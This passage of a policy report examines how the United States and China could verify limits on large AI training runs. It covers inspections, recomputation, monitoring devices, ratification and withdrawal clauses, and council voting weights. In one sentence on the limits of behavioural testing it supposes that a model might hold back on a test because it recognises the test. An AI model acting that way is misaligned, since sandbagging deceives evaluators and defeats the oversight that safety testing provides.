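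Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried. In a Type One inspection, inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. There is no similarly simple way to hide a model's design in a data centre while showing how much compute it used. Inspectors can count chips without learning much about a model, but they cannot see how many FLOP were used to train it.

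After a visit, the inspectors and their escorts signed a factual report. Each government then decided for itself whether the other was complying.

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, arguing that Western restrictions on flights and visas kept its inspectors out of the United States while American inspectors could still reach Russia. The United States declared Russia in violation the following January. Whatever the merits of Russia's complaint, the two sides' equal inspection rights had come to depend on airlines and consulates, some of them in third countries. Both sides could still watch missile silos by satellite after the inspections ended, but satellites would be much less useful for checking what the chips in a data centre were doing.

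### Who sees the evidence

Reciprocal national teams are one of four arrangements that negotiators could use, separately or together.

| Arrangement | Who sees the raw evidence | Who signs the finding | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| International staff | The inspectorate | The head of the inspectorate | Secrets from many countries, if a spy or hacker reaches the inspectorate's files |
| Reciprocal national teams | The rival's inspectors, under escort | Each government separately | Site layouts and working methods, directly to the rival |
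| Parallel national verification | The home government | The home government | Little, beyond what it chooses to publish |
| Network of national institutes | The home institute and any partners it invites | The home institute, if the others accept its results | Test methods and details of dangerous capabilities |

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an international staff for an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. National laws would make developers and data-centre operators keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat governed by both countries would receive narrow extracts and check them much as the inspectorate does in the first worked example. The number of Americans and Chinese on the staff would matter less than who controlled the secretariat's leadership. It would still matter somewhat, because governments tend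 to object to particular inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 when it barred several of the IAEA's most experienced ones.

Daley worries most about what the extracts would reveal. Even totals of chip use could show how often a developer runs experiments, how reliable a country's computers are, and how quickly the country could mobilise them in a crisis. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. He therefore wants the inspected state to be able to check what the secretariat collected, kept and passed on. He thinks it is still conjecture that engineers can separate proof of compliance from secrets well enough to work against a hostile government.

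Parallel national verification avoids the problem because each government checks only its own developers. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls "AI safety in parallel" modest and pragmatic. It could begin without a treaty, but each side would have to take the other's word for the results. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, leaves open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing its own rules.

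Neither the United States nor China currently has much of a system to confirm. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, report that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. The main federal testing centre has $15 million a year, while Britain's has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers one. In China, they write, several ministries and agencies share oversight, and no central body specialises in AI safety.

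Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in the Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. But the rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public, so they might not cover a model that a company uses only internally. No Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such a role for American developers, but no US regulation requires it.

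Parallel checks may still have to come first. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote shortly before the September summit that substantive talks could start only after Washington had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies.

### A network of national institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would give most of the technical work to national AI safety institutes, the government testing bodies from which Belfield's agency would grow. The institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it as training methods improved. Institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to some or all of its inner workings.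 If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the states would have to make sure that development paused.

Scholefield and colleagues propose that accredited private auditors check each developer's security and management, and that data-centre companies report how much compute their customers use. They also suggest that an international body might carry out inspections, since that could reduce suspicion between states. They regard American and Chinese membership as necessary.

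Their plan builds on existing work. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. But the two countries are allies, and the developers had agreed to cooperate. An institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so the others would have to recognise its results. China has no official counterpart, although researchers have identified five Chinese institutions that together perform similar functions.

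A Chinese institute might test a Chinese model and report that training can safely continue, while American experts who have read the report disagree. Scholefield and colleagues do not specify how many institutes must agree before a pause. If one institute is enough to trigger a pause, each rival can stop the other's developers, much as under MIRI's double signature. If only the home institute counts, the network amounts to each country verifying its own developers, with better reports.

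Agreement between the institutes would still leave some questions open. Britain's institute has warned that its tests cannot certify that a system is safe, and *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) makes the same point about behavioural tests in general. A test can show that a model can write attack code, but a model that fails the test might have succeeded with different instructions, or might have held back because it recognised the test. The institutes are therefore best at looking for danger above the threshold, while finding out whether someone has trained a large model in secret requires other methods.

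### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), sorts those methods into three groups. The Safe AI Forum, a research organisation, published it on 24 November. The paper begins by turning broad goals into claims that someone can check, such as "this cluster trained no model in October" rather than "China develops AI responsibly". It then discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which the researchers regard as complementary and unequally mature.

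Oversight relies on people, such as auditors, inspectors and employees who report violations. It is the most familiar of the three, since governments already audit banks and inspect reactors. Both sides must trust that the inspectors are honest and competent, and that the host has shown them everything relevant. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also includes legal protection for employees who can attest to what their company did, but outsiders would find it hard to rely on that protection in a country that punishes leaks severely.

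Inspectors also need equipment. Someone standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

Proof-based methods supply evidence that another party can check by calculation. An article in Lawfare explains that, with suitable cryptography, a developer can run an agreed program on its private data and show a rival the result. The rival can confirm that the right program ran on the right data without seeing the data. Recomputation, which means repeating declared work, is a related but less elegant method that Scher and Thiergart include in compute accounting.

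How much the checker must repeat depends on how small a violation it wants to catch. Take the run of $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP from the first worked example and divide it into 10,000 equal pieces. Suppose the developer has falsified 100 of them to hide other training, which would come to $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just over MIRI's limit. If the checker repeats 300 pieces at random, it finds at least one false piece with probability

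$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\ \text{per cent}.$$

With only 30 pieces, the probability is 26 per cent. The larger sample would take $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or about 105 days on 1,000 chips. A treaty that relied on recomputation would therefore need a fairly large data centre, erased after each check, that both governments trusted with developers' code and data.

Engineers are a long way from that. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes a pilot of recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo builds this equipment, so it has a reason to be optimistic, but even the work it describes is at an early stage. Confidential computing, in which a chip isolates data and attests to the program it runs, is available on Nvidia's H100 and some newer chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it usable on a limited scale for work that is not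 very sensitive, but thinks the most sensitive work would need serious investment in security.

Infrastructure-based methods build the check into chips, networks or power supplies. A device on a network cable can measure how much data passes between groups of chips, and a chip can help prove its own location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) surveys checks on the location, users and uses of exported chips that could be ready in about a year. Avellar and Grunewald designed these checks for American export controls, to be carried out by the Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors, and think the checks could also help monitor international agreements.

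Verification is harder for a treaty body than for an exporter trying to catch smugglers, because the government being inspected controls the building. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification equipment on racks of H100 servers against a government-funded team that tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make the results more useful than a company demonstration. Both sides of a treaty would have to trust whoever designed and made the chips and monitoring devices, and whoever holds their cryptographic keys.

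The three approaches overlap in practice. Amodo's pilot uses devices on network cables to collect the data that recomputation then checks, and inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody had bypassed the cables.

### Who designs and tests the instruments

With 18 visits a year under matched inspections, State B could inspect only 9 per cent of State A's 200 sites, but such monitoring devices could cover all of them. In the disputed American training run, which the developer said had stopped on day 85, a reliable log could show whether training continued past day 88. It would not matter whether the inspector who collected the log was American, Chinese or Swiss, as long as each government could verify it.

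The argument about parity would then move to the devices. An American instrument in a Chinese data centre might pass secrets to Washington, while a Chinese one might conceal a forbidden training run. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) traces some of China's scepticism about American hardware to 2025, when Beijing rebuked Nvidia after US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. If a treaty relied on features inside Nvidia's chips, both sides would depend on an American company for verification equipment.

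Both governments therefore need to test the same instrument, the host to check that it leaks nothing and the rival to check that the host has not rigged it.

Suppose the treaty calls for 100 monitoring devices in a Chinese data centre. A Chinese factory makes 150 to a shared design, and American experts choose 50 at random to take apart. If one device is rigged, they have a one-in-three chance of finding it. If five are rigged, the chance of finding at least one is about 87 per cent. These figures assume that the experts would recognise a rigged device. Sampling works well against widespread tampering but poorly against a single rigged device, and it would not reveal an unnoticed flaw in the shared design. The two countries would also need to design the device together and let outsiders attack it.

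They could go further and install two devices at each point, one made in each country. Monitoring equipment does not need the most advanced chips, so China could probably make its own. But two devices would produce more false alarms than one. If each of the 240 sites had one pair, and each device raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of months, the inspectorate would have about 58 false alarms a year to investigate. The number of visits would depend on the false-alarm rate, and a matched quota of 18 visits each would be too small.

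Using several checks helps only if they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each miss 40 per cent of violations, only about 6 per cent of violations escape all three. If the checks all depend on keys held by the same manufacturer, a compromise of that manufacturer could defeat all three.

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while specialists from the other country measured the blast. Scientists from both countries compared sensors close to the explosion with distant seismometers, so neither side had to accept the other's claims about equipment it had never used. Two years later, the governments completed new verification rules for an old treaty limiting nuclear tests, and the treaty finally entered into force.

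A modern version could put American and Chinese devices on one small cluster in a third country, using a model with no commercial value. Engineers from both sides would try to cheat, then publish a general account of what worked and keep confidential any details that would help a real violator. The experiment would not expose any frontier developer's secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) concludes that verification mechanisms are among the areas that may suit joint research. There is some Chinese interest too. The Safe AI Forum paper has several Chinese co-authors, and Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, argues that cryptography can already prove things to an outsider without revealing a model's parameters or data.

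### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, said on Fox News in September 2026 that, unlike with the Soviet Union, it would be impossible to verify whether China honoured an AI commitment. The Associated Press quoted him as saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify".

Nobody can yet verify frontier AI training to the standard that a strict treaty would need. Engineers have tried recomputation on one rack, and the United States and China have no instruments that both trust. Neither recomputation nor software that attests to a chip's work would find a data centre that China had never declared. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, has published a more basic objection, which is that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy across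 the economy.

Some violations are much easier to find than others, so "can't verify" is too sweeping. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, outsiders can detect a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents, though the figure comes from a single analysis of open sources and the survey did not look closely at deliberate concealment. Suppose that China hides a 10,000-chip site and that American intelligence has a 10 per cent chance of finding it in any 30 days, through satellites, purchase records or a defector. At 40 per cent utilisation, the site would need 439 days to reach the imaginary treaty's ceiling of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and the chance of discovery before then would be 79 per cent.

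Under MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the same site would need only three days, and the chance of discovery during the run would fall to 1 per cent. MIRI's draft compensates by banning the unmonitored cluster itself. If construction took a year and the monthly chance of discovery were the same, American intelligence would have a 72 per cent chance of finding the site before it opened. This offers little reassurance if the site already existed when the treaty began, or if it held only 1,000 chips.

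The 10 per cent is a guess, and no public source could supply the true figure. But it shows that Sacks would need to specify how large a violation he has in mind and how soon it would have to be found. American negotiators in the 1980s used a test of this kind. They wanted to detect any militarily significant Soviet violation in time to respond, but did not expect to catch every violation.

Outsiders can sometimes identify the chips used to train Chinese models without China's help. According to Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*, the researcher Will Depue reported in November 2026 that the published parameters of six Chinese models contained traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States restricts. Training starts from pseudorandom numbers whose arrangement depends partly on the type of chip, and some of that pattern can survive training. His method gave the right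 answer for all 24 models whose developers had already disclosed their hardware. Anyone with the files and a suitable chip could repeat the test. But it cannot show where the chips were or how long they ran, and outsiders cannot use it on a model whose developer never publishes its parameters.

Research could narrow the remaining gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Baker's argument that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would be no greater than those managed in nuclear arms control. That is a forecast about work that engineers have mostly not done, so it doesn't refute Sacks's claim about the present. It is a good reason to fund the work now, because a government that waited until it wanted a treaty would not have the instruments it needed.

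Even with more research, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Both were political judgments, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It allowed underground tests, which would have required inspectors to verify. An AI treaty could similarly start by covering training runs that need tens of thousands of chips and leave smaller ones for later.

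## Entry into force, withdrawal and changes in who holds compute

Even a treaty limited to large training runs would take effect only after enough governments had ratified it. The entry-into-force clause sets the number of ratifications required and sometimes lists particular states that must be among them. Any state on that list can block the whole body by not ratifying.

### Three ratification rules

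The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, dates from 1996 but has not entered into force. It does so only 180 days after all 44 states listed in it have ratified it (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). These are the states that took part in the 1996 disarmament conference in Geneva and appeared in the IAEA's catalogues of power and research reactors. Negotiators wanted to include every country that might be able to build a bomb, but this method also gave a veto to Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire, which had only research reactors. India objected to making the treaty depend on its ratification and refused to sign.

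Thirty years later the treaty has 179 parties, but nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, according to the Associated Press' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The number of ratifications can also fall. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States, according to Kommersant.

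The list is almost impossible to correct because parties can propose amendments only after the treaty enters into force. They therefore cannot remove a holdout until it has ratified. The states that have ratified may hold conferences on how to bring the treaty into force sooner, but the treaty gives these conferences no power to waive a missing ratification.

The NPT needed far fewer governments. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which were its depositaries (the governments that keep the official documents), and by 40 other states. The treaty took effect in March 1970, 20 months after it opened for signature, and France and China could not delay it by staying out.

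The Chemical Weapons Convention was to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, and no particular state had to be among them. Hungary supplied the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996) noted that neither the United States nor Russia, the only states that openly possessed chemical weapons, had ratified by then.

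That gave the US Senate a deadline. A state outside the convention could not sit on the first Executive Council. Its companies would also face restrictions on trade in some chemicals, so the American chemical industry lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Approval required a two-thirds majority, so eight changed votes would have defeated it. China deposited its ratification on the same day as the United States, and Russia followed in November. By the end of April 1998 all three had declared production facilities, as the Arms Control Association's *States-Parties and Signatories to The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1998) shows.

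An AI agreement could copy any of these rules. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Model | AI version | Who could stop it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty | 20 named states with large clusters or chip industries | Any of the 20 |
| NPT | The United States, China and any 20 others | The United States or China |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 30 states | Nobody |

If each named state independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying within five years, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 36 per cent for a list of 20 and 10 per cent for a list of 44. In practice, governments also wait for each other. Many analysts think China is waiting for the United States to ratify the test ban, and Pakistan is unlikely to move before India. Taiwan could not ratify an AI treaty, so naming it on the list would prevent the treaty from ever entering into force. Its chip factories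 would therefore need the separate arrangement described earlier.

If entry into force depended only on the number of ratifications, the agreement could start without the states that matter most. WAICO's 38 founders could bring into force a 30-state treaty that covered no American developer. The 20 countries behind the Finnish-Norwegian Call would need ten more, and they include neither the United States nor China. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule worked partly because Washington and Moscow had supported the convention from the beginning, and partly because exclusion would have hurt American companies. But the United States controls much of the trade in AI chips, so it could put more pressure on the members than they could put on it.

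The NPT's rule suits a verifying body best because neither rival would have to accept inspectors before the other had ratified, and no third state could hold up both. Negotiators would have to make sure that some of the other 20 ratifying states had data centres, perhaps by requiring at least ten of them to host large clusters. However, 34 of the 100 US senators could still block the agreement. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, three years after President Clinton signed it.

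To limit the damage if either rival had not ratified after two years, a fallback clause would let the states that had ratified vote to start a chip registry and joint testing of instruments among themselves. The ceiling on training would still take effect only once both rivals had ratified.

### Starting work before the treaty

The test-ban treaty has a working organisation even though it is not in force. Its signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996, according to the CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty*. The commission runs a worldwide network of sensors, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Nobody can request an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect, but the commission can monitor tests fairly well without inspections because an underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. A training run leaves no comparable signal, so being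 unable to enter buildings would hamper an AI body much more.

A provisional body also depends on states that have not fully committed. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems now threaten nuclear-test monitoring. Governments that receive the data without ratifying also have less reason to ratify. The United States and China already get seismic readings on each other's test sites without having to admit inspectors.

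An AI body could still do useful work in this period, because the early steps don't need a treaty in force. Chipmakers could report their sales, and engineers from both rivals could test monitoring devices on a small cluster. Belfield's proposed chip agreement would start with unique identity numbers and a registry, then add records of each chip's owners and random audits, and later add security features inside the chips.

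Scher and colleagues outline six stages for MIRI's draft, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start to track chips and make limited declarations.
2. The two governments tell each other every year, in confidence, about their most consequential AI systems and the location and capacity of their data centres. They also give notice of large training runs. Other states begin voluntary disclosures in the same format.
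3. The two powers lead negotiations on the limits in the draft and test ways to check how chips are used. More countries make commitments.
4. The agreement takes effect, with its ban on large runs and its monitored data centres.
5. Governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build it under continued controls.

The first two stages have a big practical advantage: a US president can make such political commitments without Senate approval. Washington and Beijing have so far taken these stages out of order. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an incident channel, which resembles the secure channels of stage two, but neither has declared its chips to the other.

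The plan has no dates and no test for when a stage is complete, so either power could stay at stage two indefinitely and collect the other's disclosures. Smaller states would also fill in forms that the two powers had designed. MIRI's draft counts several deadlines from its entry into force but does not specify which ratifications would bring it into force, so even the move to stage four is undefined.

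Countries that join later will want time to comply. The NPT requires negotiations on inspections to begin by the day a latecomer joins, and the resulting agreement to take effect within 18 months. At the current growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's stock of AI chips would grow sixfold in that time. MIRI's proposed deadline of 120 days for registering large clusters and moving them into monitored buildings is closer to what is needed. However, a country like Malaysia might have to depend on foreign companies' records to meet that deadline.

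### Leaving the treaty

Most arms treaties let a state leave if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice under the NPT, 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, six months under the test-ban treaty and 12 months under MIRI's draft. If State A from the earlier breakout example obeyed the limits until its notice ran out, it would finish its training run 119 days after announcing its departure with a 90-day notice period, or 394 days after with a 12-month one.

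North Korea found a gap in the NPT's withdrawal clause. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it on the 89th day. In January 2003 it declared that only one day of the notice period remained and that it would leave the treaty the next day. The other parties have never agreed on whether this was valid. An AI treaty should require a state that cancels its notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

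The rules on a departing state's chips matter more than the length of its notice. Under MIRI's draft, the state must move its large clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the council approves, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond anything they readily found in past treaties. At the 2025 price used earlier, State A would give up chips worth $310 billion and State B $62 billion. A government leaving in order to race would refuse, and enforcement under the draft would then depend on sanctions, sabotage or force.

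The draft's withdrawal article also does not suspend the vote of a council member that has given notice, so China could give notice and then refuse to approve any destination for its own chips. Once China had left, the United States would be the only council member, so it could reach consensus alone and amend the agreement for every remaining party. A two-member council should probably dissolve when either member leaves, with its powers passing to the conference of all parties.

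Scher and colleagues mention tougher options, such as switches that would let each rival permanently shut down the other's clusters, or placing important clusters in third countries that could seize them. The switches would shut down any hospitals and banks that used the same chips, and someone might steal the codes. A host country would face pressure from both sides.

Nuclear trade offers a more modest model. American law requires nuclear export agreements to let the United States demand its material and equipment back if the buyer ends IAEA inspections. Chips sold under an AI treaty could carry a similar condition, and their owners could be required to admit inspectors for as long as the chips work, even if the owner's country leaves the treaty. This would cover an American-owned data centre in Malaysia, but not the chips that China makes for itself. Most of the chips in the United States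 come from Taiwanese factories, and Taiwan is very unlikely to ask for them back.

A state that withdraws cannot be made to give back the data it has already received. MIRI's draft requires each party to update a register every 90 days with the location, type and number of chips in its large clusters, and the technical body passes everything it receives to the United States and China. If either power left, it would keep a recent record of where its rival's data centres are, which would help anyone planning sabotage. If the inspectorate kept the raw register and gave members only its findings, a departing state would leave with much less. The inspectorate should keep its own records on the departing state, because they would be the best available estimate of what that state could do next.

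### Russia without a council seat

A state can also lose its place on the council while remaining a party. In 2022 Russia failed to win re-election to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, falling six votes short of the 86 it needed, and it failed again in 2025. Russia also lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in the November 2023 vote described earlier, and did not win it back a year later.

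Neither defeat changed Russia's duties. In May 2025 the ICAO council, on which Russia no longer sat, found that Russia had broken the aviation convention over the shooting down of flight MH17 above Ukraine in 2014. Russia rejected the decision but stayed in the organisation. It is still a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges it to declare its relevant chemical plants and open them to routine inspection. Wasil and colleagues report that Syria lost some of its rights under that convention after it used chemical weapons, while the ban continued to apply to it.

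A great power without a seat is still legally bound and subject to inspection, but its government decides whether to admit inspectors. A seat does not guarantee access either, since Russia had equal representation on New START's commission when it stopped inspections in 2022. Russia had little to gain by leaving ICAO because its airlines need the agency's common rules to fly abroad. A country with its own chips and developers would lose less by leaving an AI body.

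Losing a council seat would be serious if the seat came with access to evidence. Under MIRI's draft, only the United States and China receive all the technical body's information. If China lost such a seat in a vote, it would still have to admit inspectors but would no longer see what they found in American data centres. No government of either country would accept being in that position. The treaty could avoid the problem by giving every state that hosts large clusters the evidence needed to judge a rival's compliance, whether or not it has a council seat. ICAO also lets a state without a seat take part, without a vote, when its council discusses a matter that especially affects that state.

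The two powers will want seats they cannot lose in an election. But permanent seats outlast the conditions that justified them, as they have on the UN Security Council.

### How fast shares can change

Those conditions could change quickly for compute. If the world's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, as Stanford HAI estimates, it would grow about 119-fold in four years. Chips in use when the treaty took effect would then make up less than 1 per cent of the total, so each country's share would depend almost entirely on the chips it had bought since.

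There is less evidence on how national shares of compute change over time. The published estimates for China use different measures, so they cannot show a trend. Europe 2031 assumes a slow rise, but export controls or Chinese chip production could easily change that.

A much faster change would not require anything extraordinary. Suppose that State B's share rises from 15 to 30 per cent in four years while the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year. State B's own stock has to grow by

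$$3.3 \times \left(\frac{30}{15}\right)^{1/4} \approx 3.9$$

times a year, while everyone else's grows about 3.1-fold. A few very large data centres, or a few months' delay in a rival's deliveries, could account for a gap of that size in a single year.

### Fixed seats, reviews and formulas

Suppose State B starts with 15 of the council's 100 votes and decisions need 80, so State B can block a decision once it has more than 20. The table shows its votes if the weights never change, if a review resets them to current shares every three years, and if a formula does so every year.

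| Year | Share of compute | Fixed votes | Votes with a three-year review | Votes with an annual formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 17.8% | 15 | 15 | 17.8 |
| 2 | 21.2% | 15 | 15 | 21.2 |
| 3 | 25.2% | 15 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 15 | 25.2 | 30 |

State B gets a veto in the second year under the formula and in the third under the review. With fixed votes it never gets one, although by the fourth year its share of compute is twice what its votes reflect. It might then decide it would do better outside the treaty.

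Fixed votes at least let every government know what it is ratifying, and they give nobody a reason to buy chips to gain votes. A formula renews that incentive every year. Basing the formula on a three-year average would smooth out sudden jumps, and in this example would delay State B's veto until the third year, but the incentive would remain.

A scheduled review is only as strong as its rule for making decisions. The test-ban treaty allows its first review ten years after entry into force, and a single negative vote defeats an amendment. Parties to the NPT review it every five years but have never changed its text, since an amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear powers and every member of the IAEA's board. At current growth, the stock of AI chips would increase 36-fold in the three years between MIRI's conferences and about 390-fold in five years. If State A could veto a new allocation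 at the review, State B would still have 15 votes in year four.

The treaty can reverse that default by having a formula agreed at the start take effect at each review unless the council votes to keep the old allocation. State A could then not preserve its votes by blocking a decision. The NPT's founders took a similar approach to its duration. They set an initial term of 25 years and let a majority of the parties decide how long to extend it after that, so no single state could end the treaty by refusing to agree. In 1995 the parties made it permanent.

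The test-ban treaty has a faster procedure for changing technical details. Its Executive Council can recommend a change, for example to the list of monitoring stations, and the change passes if no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the conference of all parties decides. An AI treaty could use this procedure to update the list of regions that elect council members, or the number of chips that qualifies a state as a major host, but it would make changing the rivals' votes too easy.

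The United States would probably favour votes frozen at today's shares, which would preserve its lead on the council even if its lead in data centres shrank. It might prefer the formula if it expected export controls to keep holding China back. A formula would reward China for catching up but would let the US Commerce Department influence China's votes through export controls. China's safest choice is a fixed seat equal to the American one. Both powers therefore have good reasons to want a fixed rule, but they would disagree over whether to set the ratio of their votes at 75 to 15 or one to one.

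India, the Gulf states and other countries that are building quickly would gain most from regular reviews. The chipmaking states might resist them because their claim is based on factories, which a count of chips in use would not include.

These preferences leave some room for a bargain. The treaty could name the United States and China as equal permanent members and review the other seats every three years, with a formula as the default. Changes in compute could then affect what each state owes without affecting the balance between the two rivals. If the inspectorate made 120 visits a year and allocated them by share of compute, State B would receive 18 a year when the treaty started and 36 by year four, and its dues would also double.
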